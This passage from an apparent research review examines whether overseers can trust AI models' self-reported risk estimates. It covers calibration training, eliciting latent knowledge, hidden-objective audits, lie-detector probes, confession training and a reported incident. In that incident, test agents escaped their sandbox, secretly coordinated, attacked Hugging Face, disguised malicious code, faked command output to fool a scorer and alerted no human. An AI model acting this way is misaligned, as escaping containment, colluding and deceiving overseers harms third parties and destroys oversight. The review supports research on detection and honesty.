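*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses the logarithmic score but avoids the incentive to give wrong answers. The model answers first, and training then rewards only the confidence it states in that fixed answer. The method also caps the most extreme penalties. The model states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10, which is too coarse for the release case, where the overseer needs to distinguish 8% from 15%.

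The table compares calibration errors with and without calibration training. The model without it was trained on correctness alone in Damani and colleagues' experiments, and was the original model in Bani-Harouni and colleagues' experiments.

| Training questions | Test questions | Without | With |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA (Damani and colleagues) | HotpotQA | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| | six other sets | 0.46 | 0.21 |
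| Mathematics (Damani and colleagues) | mathematics | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| | five other sets | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Trivia (Bani-Harouni and colleagues) | trivia | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| | medical exams | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| | common sense | 0.28 | 0.29 |

On the common-sense questions, calibration training did not reduce the error, but it raised the chance that a random correct answer received a higher confidence than a random wrong one from 54% to 64% (guessing would give 50%). An overseer could use these confidences, but only after checking enough answers of the same kind to correct them.

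Bani-Harouni and colleagues also trained a separate probe to predict whether answers were correct. It was slightly better calibrated than their model on trivia (an error of 0.019) but much worse on the common-sense questions (0.48). Low error on familiar questions therefore doesn't reliably predict how well a method will do on new ones.

### Whether calibration costs accuracy

Ma and colleagues argue that rewarding accuracy and calibration together makes the two goals interfere. Suppose a model is overconfident, but more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. A training step that makes correct answers more likely also tends to raise the model's confidence, which is already too high. A step that lowers its confidence makes correct answers less likely. Their argument is compatible with Damani and colleagues' proof, which shows what the best possible model would do but not how easily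 training gets there.

To avoid the conflict, Ma and colleagues reward the answer and the stated confidence separately. They also compare the confidence with a combination of whether that answer was correct and how many of the model's attempts at the same question were correct. In their tests on mathematics, average accuracy was 4.3 percentage points higher than with Damani and colleagues' method, and calibration error was similar (0.13 compared with 0.14).

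An independent comparison was less favourable to Ma and colleagues' method. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, trained the same model with both methods. Ma and colleagues' method was again more accurate on mathematics (72% compared with 68%), but its calibration error was higher on both mathematics (0.22 compared with 0.16) and programming tasks (0.15 compared with 0.08). The combined reward therefore does seem to reduce accuracy, but it is unclear which method gives better probabilities.

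Fan and colleagues think both methods are flawed because the model writes its confidence as text. If it writes 70% and 90% equally often for the same answer, its expected Brier penalty is 0.01 higher than if it always wrote 80%. Training therefore favours stating the same number each time, and in practice the models use only a few numbers, which they give to right and wrong answers alike. On programming tasks, Ma and colleagues' method gave its highest confidence to half of all answers.

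Fan and colleagues instead reserve two tokens (units of text), one for high confidence and one for low. They use the relative probability that the model assigns to the two as its confidence, and train this number directly. On mathematics, this gave an overseer 372 usable thresholds, compared with 15 to 22 for the other trained models. When they trained on programming and tested on mathematics, the calibration error was 0.12, compared with 0.17 for Damani and colleagues' method and 0.34 for training on correctness alone. The larger number of thresholds could help with the rounding problem described in the first section, although none of these tests involved probabilities as small as one in 10,000.

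Any of these methods may fail on a new model. Xi and colleagues tried a reward like that of Damani and colleagues on a 14-billion-parameter model. After 437 training steps, the model's average confidence was still between 91% and 93%, while its accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. Training the same model to repeat a probe's estimates reduced the calibration error to 0.03. Xi and colleagues say they did little tuning of the reward-based runs, so the failure of those runs shows only that the method needs some tuning.

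### Predicting success during long tasks

Barkan and colleagues tested whether ten models predicted their success better as they worked through long tasks. They used 499 real software tasks and asked for a new estimate after every action. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. The Sonnet models gained confidence quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but also gained it slowly on tasks they went on to fail. Their estimates therefore separated success from failure less well late in a task than at the start. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

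The models' decisions suggest that their inflated estimates were mistakes rather than deliberate misreports. In the experiment with paid contracts described in the first section, the models accepted or declined work roughly as a somewhat risk-averse person would if they trusted those estimates and wanted to maximize their gains. A model that overstated its confidence would have turned down more of the contracts it expected to lose money on. However, the models had no overseer to impress, so the finding may not apply where a model has a reason to misreport.

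The newest models in that study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models have since replaced them. Overconfidence also depends partly on what the agent is asked. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* found that agents' estimates tended to be best calibrated when they were asked to look for bugs in the finished work, though they were still overconfident.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a method that rewards an agent at each step for predicting whether the whole task will succeed. The method uses repeated attempts at the same task, which developers already generate during training. In several environments, it reportedly turned a weak agent's confidence into a reliable early signal of whether the task would succeed. The method may be harder to apply to the risks of a release, because developers can rarely run the same release many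 times and count the incidents.

### Putting probabilities into words

An overseer may receive a phrase such as "very unlikely" instead of a number. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models sets of 100 risk estimates, such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12, and asked each model to choose one of seven phrases for the likelihood and another for the uncertainty. Their calibration score, which is at best 1, measures whether a model chooses stronger phrases for higher values, not whether its words match observed frequencies.

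GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 on likelihood, and the next-best model scored 0.78. GPT-5.4 always chose the same phrase for the same estimate, and its choices differed from experts' interpretations by an average of 8 percentage points. All nine models tended to overstate the likelihood.

The models did much worse on uncertainty. None scored above 0.40 on the main measure, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.37. They mostly chose middling phrases such as "somewhat certain", whether the estimates were close together or far apart. Measuring uncertainty by the variance of the estimates raised GPT-5.4's score to 0.57. Giving the models summary figures didn't help, so Cerda-Mardini and colleagues conclude that the models have trouble choosing the words rather than calculating the statistics.

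An overseer who can still order more tests may need to treat an 8% estimate based on thousands of trials differently from an 8% guess, but the model's wording could make the two look the same. Verbal phrases can also hide the difference between acceptable and unacceptable risks, even when they are used correctly. On the scale used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, "unlikely" covers 0 to 33%, so it would fit both an 8% and a 30% risk of an incident.

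### Forecasting world events

Forecasting tournaments test models on questions whose answers will only be known later. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares models with superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in earlier tournaments. In October 2025, the superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.081 after adjusting for the difficulty of the questions, and the best model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101. Using a linear extrapolation, the institute projected that models would catch up around November 2026.

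On the forecasting site Metaculus, professional forecasters scored higher than the best bots in each quarterly comparison from mid-2024 to mid-2025. But a system from the start-up Mantic came eighth against mostly human entrants in the site's summer 2025 contest. Developers have since released much stronger models, so these results probably understate what current models can do.

Past forecasting questions are also useful for training. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from a prediction market. The model was at least as accurate as OpenAI's much larger o1, and it was better calibrated.

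Tournament questions are closer to the release case than trivia questions are, but a few hundred of them are too few to show whether a forecaster distinguishes a risk of one in 1,000 from one in 10,000. The forecaster also usually has no interest in the outcome, whereas the model in the release case does.

### From questions we can check to questions we can't

Researchers need the answers to measure calibration, so no experiment can directly measure it on questions nobody can check. The closest substitute is to train on one kind of question and test on another, as in the table above. Training usually helped on the new questions, so the models seem to have learned something general about when they are likely to be wrong. But calibration errors were often several times larger than on familiar questions, and in one case training didn't help. Kadavath and colleagues similarly found in 2022 that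 models trained to predict whether they could answer a question could partly do so on new tasks, but struggled to stay calibrated.

Moving to the release case is a much bigger step than moving from trivia to medical exams. All of these tests used questions with short, definite answers, many of which the model might have learned. The model may have no stored answer to a question about its own future behaviour, as Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest, and calibration training can't supply missing information. At best, it could teach the model to report that it lacks the information.

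The model's stake in the answer may be a bigger problem. None of the calibration projects described here trained a model and then gave it a reason to misreport, as Arghal and colleagues' game did. A model could learn to be calibrated on test questions and still understate the risk of its own release. If it could tell the two kinds of question apart, it would earn the same reward in training whether or not it understated that risk, because nobody scores the answer about the release.

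### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a version of this problem that can arise even if the model has no goals. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and has learned to predict what the cameras will show. A thief might steal the diamond and place a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI's internal model might represent the theft, but people watching the video would think the diamond was safe.

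The developer trains a *reporter*, an addition to the AI that answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?", and rewards it when its answers match those of human graders. The developer hopes to get what Christiano, Cotra and Xu call a *direct translator*, a reporter that puts what the AI knows into ordinary language. But training could instead produce a *human simulator*, which answers with whatever a grader would believe. Both reporters give the same answers and earn the same reward whenever the graders are right. When the thief fools the camera, which is when the developer most needs the truth, their answers differ.

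A proper scoring rule doesn't solve this, because it rewards the reporter for predicting whatever answer the graders record. If they mislabel 2% of the training questions, a direct translator that gives the true answer with 100% probability has an average Brier penalty of 0.02, while a perfect human simulator has none. Training would then favour the simulator. In the release case, the AI might contain the information that the risk is 15%, while the reporter gives 8% because well-informed graders would believe that figure.

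Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider several ways to favour the direct translator, and for each they look for a plausible case in which it fails:

- **Better graders.** The developer could give the graders more time, more tools and help from other AIs. The reporter might then simulate these better-informed graders and still fail on questions beyond their understanding.
- **A preference for simple reporters.** Translation might seem simpler than simulating a person. But if the AI represents the world very differently from people, the translation could be more complicated than the simulation.
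- **A preference for fast reporters.** The AI has already worked out what happened, so reading off the answer should take less computation than simulating a grader. But finding the diamond in a very detailed internal model could take longer than estimating what a person would conclude from the video.

Requiring consistent answers doesn't help much either, because a simulated grader can have a coherent set of false beliefs, just as copies of a model can give consistent false estimates.

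In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, which had published *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, held a contest for new proposals. It received 197 and awarded 32 prizes, but none solved the problem. One plausible counterexample was enough to reject a method. A rejected method might still work on most real models, but a developer that couldn't check its model's answers would have no direct way of knowing whether the method had worked on that model.

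### An estimator with no stake in the outcome

Another approach is to get the estimate from a system that has no interest in the decision. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains observations and answers questions but has no goals of its own. It could serve as a guardrail by estimating how likely an AI agent's proposed action is to cause harm and blocking the action if the probability is above a limit.

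The estimator would consider many theories about the world and weight each by how well it explains the data. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio and colleagues study cautious ways of combining these theories. Suppose three theories have weights of 90%, 9% and 1%, and imply a risk of harm of 2%, 30% and 60%. The weighted average is about 5%, which is within a 10% limit. A cautious estimator might instead use the highest risk implied by any theory with a weight of at least 5%. That gives 30%, so it would block the action. This protects the overseer if the second theory is true, but also blocks many harmless actions.

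The bias b of such an estimator, as defined earlier, would be zero. Bengio and colleagues also want to train it so that it gains nothing by making its own predictions come true, unlike the forecaster in the bank-run example. However, there are several objections to the proposal.

The estimator still has to learn what counts as harm, mostly from what people have written, so it could end up predicting what people would call harmful instead of what is harmful. Bengio and colleagues want it to treat human statements as evidence of what people say, and to represent separately whether those statements are true. This could help, but someone would still have to confirm that its internal representation of harm matches ours, which is again the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The mathematical guarantees also depend on the estimator weighing all the relevant theories correctly, which a real neural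 network can only approximate.

Another objection is economic. Gwern Branwen argued in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that systems that can act and choose their own data will outperform those that only answer questions, so developers will keep building agents. Using the estimator as a guardrail partly answers this, because developers can still build agents. But the estimator must then understand an agent's plans well enough to recognize dangerous ones, which may require it to be about as capable as the agent.

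Finally, an agent may search for plans that the estimator misjudges. If the estimator wrongly approves one in 1,000 dangerous plans and its errors are independent, an agent that submits 1,000 different dangerous plans has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. The overseer could therefore approve a dangerous plan even if the estimator is honest, well calibrated on ordinary plans and indifferent to the outcome, because the agent chooses which plans to submit.

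## Experiments on models that hold something back

If researchers set the true answers themselves, they can study a model's responses to questions that outsiders couldn't check. They train a model to have a hidden aim, keep a secret or lie about some subject, and usually train it to deny this as well. Then they test ways of eliciting the truth. The calibration experiments gave models no reason to misreport, and the advice games gave them one in the prompt. Most models in this section learned to conceal something during training, which is closer to the release case.

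### Searching for a hidden aim

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a small Claude model on invented documents about reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The documents described 52 biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of them and to hide that it was doing so. The model also developed a general tendency to seek high scores from reward models. Four teams that didn't know about this tendency then investigated the model. Three found it, but the fourth, the only team without access to the model's weights or training data, did not.

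*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, which can repeat the exercise many times. The researchers made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Many versions readily disclosed their behaviour when asked, so they trained them not to. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. An audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

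Conversation alone succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best additional tool, which used another model to write many varied texts for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Across all tools, it averaged 51.3% for models trained on documents describing the planted behaviour, with the weaker training against confessing, and 22.2% for models trained on examples of the behaviour, with the stronger training. For the second group, no tool beat plain conversation by more than about two percentage points. Nobody knows which group a future model with a hidden aim would resemble.

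The models in *AuditBench* seldom confessed, and the investigator often succeeded because the behaviour showed in their ordinary answers, as when a flattering model also flattered the investigator. Examining ordinary answers helps less in the release case, where the overseer is worried about behaviour that may appear only after release.

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) studied narrower secrets. One type of model had learned to assume that the user was a woman (or a man) and wrote accordingly, but denied knowing the user's gender. Another followed a coded instruction that it refused to reveal. The third gave hints about a secret word without saying it. A smaller model acted as auditor and tried to guess the secret, with or without help from various methods. The best methods wrote the beginning of the model's answer, or of the user's next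 message, and let the model continue. With these methods, the auditor identified the gender and the coded instruction more than 90% of the time. They helped little with the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed it.

These success rates are for an auditor that already knew what kind of secret to look for. Random guessing would have gotten the gender right half the time, and the auditor had five attempts at the coded instruction. An overseer who asks about the risk of a release may not know whether the model is hiding anything.

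### Training a model to be honest

A developer can also try to make the model more honest in general instead of searching for a secret. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) compared many ways of doing this in five settings. Two used the released Claude Sonnet 3.7, which gave false answers when it was playing a role or when the user seemed to intend harm. The other three used specially trained models: the one with the hidden aim described above, one that followed coded instructions, and one that did badly at mathematics unless the prompt contained a password.

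Without any intervention, the models answered honestly 27% of the time on average. Training them to answer honestly when prompts on unrelated subjects encouraged deception raised this to 52%. Adding a prompt that asked for honesty raised it to 65%. The model with the hidden aim improved least. It was honest about its aim in 10% of answers with prompting and 36% after honesty training. Wang and colleagues are unsure how well this model knows its own aim, so ignorance may explain part of the shortfall.

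They also found that asking this model four times with an honesty prompt produced at least one honest answer about as often as their best method did in a single attempt. But the developer would then need to know which of the four answers was honest.

Training a model to admit factual mistakes can also make it admit to secret objectives. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether the answer was correct. They then gave it long tasks with a secret objective, such as obtaining the user's email address, and told it to keep the objective confidential. The original GPT-4.1 always denied having a secret objective. The retrained model nearly always admitted it, and it falsely confessed in at most 1% of the cases where it had none.

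However, the secret objectives were in the prompt, so the model could read them when it answered. It couldn't do that with a tendency acquired in training. The retrained model was also just as likely as before to carry out the secret objective, so its honesty helped only an overseer who asked.

### OpenAI's confessions

In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (December 2025), OpenAI trained GPT-5 Thinking to write a confession after its normal answer, reporting whether it followed its instructions and where it fell short. The reward for the confession depends only on its honesty and doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated on a task therefore loses no reward by admitting it.

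In tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model misbehaved and failed to admit it in an average of 4.4% of all cases. Because that total includes cases where the model did nothing wrong, the share of misconduct that went unconfessed was higher. For example, if a model misbehaves in 10% of cases and fails to admit it in 4.4% of cases, 44% of its misconduct goes unconfessed. OpenAI found that the model often confessed honestly and that training improved this modestly. In many of the cases where it failed to confess, the model seems not to have realized that it had broken an instruction.

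The method assumes that telling the truth is the easiest way to earn the second reward. OpenAI's evidence supports this assumption best for flagrant misconduct. As with rewarding confessions in general, a grader still has to judge whether the report is honest, and a model that can fool the grader about its answer may also be able to fool it about the report.

Separating the rewards also removes only one reason to lie. If the developer uses the report to decide whether to release the model, a model whose goals include being released has a new reason to leave things out. A confession also describes something the model has already done, while a risk estimate made before release concerns something that may never happen. OpenAI's figures cover one model, which newer ones have replaced, so they don't establish how honest the newer models' reports are.

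### Questioning over several turns

Follow-up questions can help identify a lie even when they are unrelated to it. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked a model a fixed series of unrelated yes-or-no questions after it made a statement. They then trained a simple classifier to recognize the patterns of answers that tended to follow lies. On lies told to achieve a goal, the classifier had an *AUROC* of 0.76. AUROC is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest statement, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

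Li and colleagues tried to uncover the model's secret objective with a short interview that began with a multiple-choice question about whether it had one, followed by three increasingly open questions. The interview recovered 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task, compared with none from the original model. When the researchers left out the multiple-choice question and asked more openly, the model more often denied having an objective or refused to answer. Once it had admitted to an objective, it tended to build on that admission.

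Of the topics that Li and colleagues tried, questions about harm worked worst. That may be partly because some of the secret objectives weren't obviously harmful, but the researchers also suspect that ordinary training makes models reluctant to call themselves harmful or unsafe. This reluctance matters when asking a model about the risk of a serious incident, since giving a high estimate would mean calling itself unsafe.

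Asking more questions in the same conversation doesn't always help. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) found in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* that models sometimes repeated their lies when asked "Did you lie?" Models of every size did better when they read a transcript and judged whether "the AI" in it had lied. Wang and colleagues likewise found that quoting the conversation worked better than asking a follow-up question. An overseer may therefore learn more by showing the conversation to a fresh copy of the model than by further questioning the copy that gave the answer.

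None of these interviews follows the protocols from the theory of long conversations, which use lotteries to keep the adviser unsure whether it will get to say more. Li and colleagues always ask the same four questions, and the investigator in *AuditBench* can ask anything until it reaches a length limit. When these interviews work, it is because the model's habit of concealment breaks down. That isn't evidence for or against the game theory, which assumes that the adviser conceals something only when it gains by doing so.

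### Probes and other lie detectors

Probes read a model's internal activations, so they don't rely on the model's statements about itself. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK AI Security Institute and found an error in the code that set the probe's threshold. After they corrected the error, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive answers.

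Cooney and colleagues then compared several lie detectors on two kinds of lie. In the first, a prompt led the model to give false answers to trivia questions. In the second, the model denied, when asked, a hidden behaviour they had trained into it. The table shows the median *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it passes. Guessing gives 0.50.

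| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe based on Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe applied to the model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions, based on Pacchiardi and colleagues' method | 0.85 | 0.50 |

All three detectors were fairly good at catching prompted lies, and across 31 models they tended to do better on the more capable ones. On trained lies, two of them were little or no better than guessing. To find out why, the researchers took some of the same hidden behaviours and put the instructions in the prompt instead of training them in. The second probe's balanced accuracy was then 0.85, so its failure seems to have come from the training. The other two failed even with the prompt, so they seem to have trouble with this sort of lie in general.

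A fourth detector, a language model that read the subject's written reasoning as well as its answer, scored 0.82 on the trained lies. But Cooney and colleagues had kept only cases in which the reasoning mentioned the hidden behaviour, which made the lies much easier for this detector to catch.

Other work has found that a detector's performance depends on the kind of lie. Hopkins and colleagues trained Gemma 3 models to recognize their own lies. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lies used in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds, barely better than simply asking the model. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) examined 2,000 probes and attributed 70.6% of the variation in their performance to the wording of the system prompts. It recommends choosing a probe for the specific deception an organization expects, which is hard for a developer that doesn't know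 how a model might mislead it.

Asking the model can work as well as a probe. In Wang and colleagues' five settings, models judged quoted transcripts of their own answers with an average AUROC of 0.82. This rose to 0.88 with both honesty training and an honesty prompt. The researchers stopped pursuing probes after poor early results. In most settings, the prompted detectors also flagged about 5% of answers to ordinary questions, although some of those answers contained errors.

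Penalizing a model during training whenever a good detector finds a lie may teach the model to evade the detector instead of making it honest. According to *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), from the research organization FAR.AI, honesty is the more likely result if the detector catches a large share of lies, the training uses existing answers instead of ones the model generates as it learns, and a strong penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

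### From a yes or no to a probability

Most of these studies test whether a model lied or try to find what it is hiding. Any numbers they use are usually ratings of a statement. Wang and colleagues' detectors score how likely a transcript is to contain a falsehood on a scale from 0 to 100, and treat scores above 50 as lies when a yes-or-no answer is required. Hopkins and colleagues report AUROC partly because it measures only whether lies score higher than honest answers, so poor calibration doesn't affect it. A detector can therefore have a high AUROC even if far fewer than 90% of the answers it rates as 90% likely to be lies are lies.

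An overseer can still turn a detector's error rates into a probability. Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a harmful aim, that any model with such an aim would deny it, and that the detector wrongly flags 1% of honest denials. Now suppose the model denies having the aim and the detector doesn't flag the denial. If the detector catches 96% of lies, the chance of a harmful aim falls from 20% to 1%. If it catches 73.2%, the chance falls to 6%. If it catches 31%, which corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 0.65, the chance falls only to 15%. Cooney and colleagues suggest that a safety argument might need at least 95% confidence that a model doesn't have a given aim. In this example, the overseer reaches that level only with the 96% detection rate, which is the original, uncorrected figure.

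These calculations are about hidden aims, and a risk estimate is harder to classify as true or false. A model that believes the risk is 15% and says 8% is lying, but so is one that believes 8.5% and says 8%. Detectors trained on statements such as "I don't know the user's gender" were not trained to tell these cases apart, and even if one caught the lie, the overseer wouldn't know that the model's honest estimate was 15%.

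### Are planted secrets a fair test?

The main objection to these experiments is that a planted secret may be easier to find than a preference that arose in training. Researchers usually add the secret in a short final stage of training on a narrow subject, which can leave obvious traces in the activations. Cywiński and colleagues encountered this problem in an earlier draft, where methods that read the activations worked unrealistically well on the model with the secret word. Mixing unrelated conversations into the training data removed the effect. They acknowledge that secrets that arise more naturally may be spread more widely through the network and be harder to extract.

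Tests with planted secrets can also make a lie detector look worse than it is, because the model may not be lying. A model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may say it by reflex. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of such models and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. They also found that the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, on which many of these models are based, sometimes confesses to hidden goals that nobody gave it.

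Researchers built 13 models that state a hidden belief in their reasoning before denying it, and tested some of them on unfamiliar tasks where the belief was relevant. One task was to translate a sentence into French, where the grammar can depend on the speaker's gender. Models trained to believe that the user was a woman, or a man, acted on that belief in 60% of these unfamiliar tasks when built from one base model and 78% when built from a newer one. Models trained to do badly at mathematics reasoned about doing badly on 94% of unfamiliar problems.

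In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) study secrets that no safety researcher planted. Chinese developers train their models to avoid or deny certain political facts, such as facts about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models sometimes give correct answers anyway, so they must know at least some of these facts. Over ten answers to each question, a small Qwen3 model revealed 26% of the relevant facts, and 73% after honesty training on unrelated subjects. Some of the simpler methods also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, but no method eliminated false answers.

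This weakens the objection, but the censored models differ from the release case in important ways. Their developers still deliberately trained them to conceal information, and the concealment seems shallow. Training on ordinary conversations made one model more truthful, and filling the prompt with unrelated exchanges also helped. The models hide public facts that they learned from text, while a model's preference for its own release might never have appeared in any text. Asking for a confession was also unreliable, since one of the two Qwen3 models admitted to errors more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones.

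Concealment that holds up in every situation may be rare. Wang and colleagues found that models trained to lie about a subject could often recognize the same lies in a transcript, which suggests that consistent deception doesn't easily arise by default, though they say they made little effort to produce it. Cooney and colleagues point out that showing that a model believes something other than what it says is already a form of lie detection. These experiments therefore couldn't use a model that never revealed its real belief in any setting, because researchers couldn't show that it was lying.

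## Records of deployed systems

When developers release a model, they usually publish a *system card*, which describes how they tested its abilities and safety. An overseer checking whether a model reports honestly on itself would look there to see how often the model makes false claims about completed work, how often it discloses that it broke a rule, and how well calibrated its stated probabilities are. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which summarizes a much longer card, gives none of these figures.

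The overview mostly compares Astra's conduct with that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. This result doesn't show whether Astra would have admitted the behaviour if someone had asked.

OpenAI publishes exact rates where a test is easy to score. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to instructions hidden in material the model reads rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The testers planted those instructions, so they could see whether the model followed them. False claims about finished work take more work to count, because someone has to check what was done. Published rates may not apply to ordinary use. OpenAI built one set of safety tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the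 error rates don't represent average traffic.

Anthropic describes alignment risk, roughly the risk that a model acts on aims its developer didn't intend, in words. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the risk "very low", though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives the same "very low" rating to the more capable Claude Fable 5 and reports no new concerning properties in Opus 5. Like a model's own verbal estimates, these developer judgements don't show whether the risk is 5% or one in 10,000, or how much higher it is for Sonnet 5 than for earlier Sonnet models.

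### What agents said during the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could exploit software flaws when some of them escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already in public use but ran here without its usual cybersecurity filters.

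The agents weren't supposed to be in contact, but about 1,200 of them found that they could leave notes for one another in a shared store of software packages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, many of them about how to cheat on tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They were often candid with one another. Agents that set off false alarms apologized and explained the mistake. When one agent tried a risky experiment and stopped responding, others warned everyone not to repeat it. They could also be overconfident. After a few unexplained restarts, one agent announced that the restarts were periodic and predicted when the next would come, but it was wrong, and other agents soon said so.

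At least one agent also made risk estimates without being asked, while considering whether to tamper with the program that would score its work. In its reasoning, it put its confidence in its existing method at more than 90% and thought that tampering could help in less than 5% of cases. It put the risk of spoiling its own result first at more than 10%, then at perhaps more than 20%, and dropped the plan. This agent had a reason to get the numbers right, because an error would hurt its own result. But it and many others also believed that the scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had set up no such check, so an honest report from these agents about how to pass the test would have been false.

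None of the agents told a human what was going on. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. Some thought that reporting wasn't their task, and some saw no way to do it but didn't look for one. Others treated the message board as the authority. One agent wanted to email the owner of a restricted dataset to ask for access, but it asked the other agents for consent first and dropped the idea when one of them vetoed it.

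OpenAI's staff learned of the activity through alerts. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents had been leaving each other notes since May, when one asked for a file it couldn't find. On June 27, a security tool flagged unusual network activity, and responders traced it to a test in which agents were using the software store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. Another alert followed in early July, after the agents' heavy use made the store unavailable.

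The agents stayed silent even though, as Wijk and colleagues found, they often recognized in their reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of their task. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the time joined the attack anyway. One reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were taking part.

Some agents gave Hugging Face false descriptions of what they were sending. One submitted malicious code under the title "Draft: CI diagnostics", which suggests a routine software check. Another described a malicious file as a "standalone metadata test".

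Agents also learned to falsify the record of their own actions. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those examined, contained commands with faked output. In one trial, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST". All the fakes the investigators found were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer. The first section treated test logs as verifiable evidence, but they are verifiable only if the model can't alter them.

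Nobody questioned these agents while they were running, so the incident doesn't show whether they would have lied if asked directly. But hundreds of agents can know that something is wrong without warning their overseer, so an overseer can't treat the absence of warnings as reassurance.

### When a model rates the evidence

Most of the transcripts were very long, often millions of tokens, and the investigators had six days at OpenAI. They therefore left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. Those agents wrote well over 1,000 pages of analysis.

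The investigators could compare some of their results with independent facts. They validated their timeline with exact times that OpenAI supplied for 20 actions. To find out how complete their data were, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one.

Judgements about conduct were harder to check. The analysis agent that described the "CI diagnostics" episode didn't make clear that the submission was malicious and deceptive. A second agent, reviewing the same episode, thought the first might have overstated the concern, because the other agents on the board had approved the action. The investigators saw no sign that either agent was lying, but they couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled them elsewhere, and they weren't confident they would have noticed.

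The figures also depended on the search criteria. A strict search found that at least 20% of the agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier searches with looser criteria, which included some other ways of tampering with the scorer, gave about 50%.

The count of agents that considered alerting a human may also have missed cases. The search flagged ten, some of which were false positives. Reading the flagged cases removes the false positives but doesn't reveal any that the search missed. Someone would have to look for those in a random sample of the other transcripts. If 1% of them contained a missed case, a sample of 100 would include at least one only 63% of the time.

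Developers also use their own models to rate work inside the company. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, so the evidence has to come from within AI companies. Anthropic's September 2026 index, which tracks how much of its AI research Claude leads, is evidence of this kind, and the company's own models supply the ratings. If the rating model always gave Claude too much credit by the same amount, the index would be too high but its trend would be right. People could check for this by rating a random sample of the work without seeing the model's ratings. If the company switched to a newer rating model between two measurements, the switch could look like a change in the research. The company could check for this by having both models rate the same work.

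### Written reasoning that is harder to monitor

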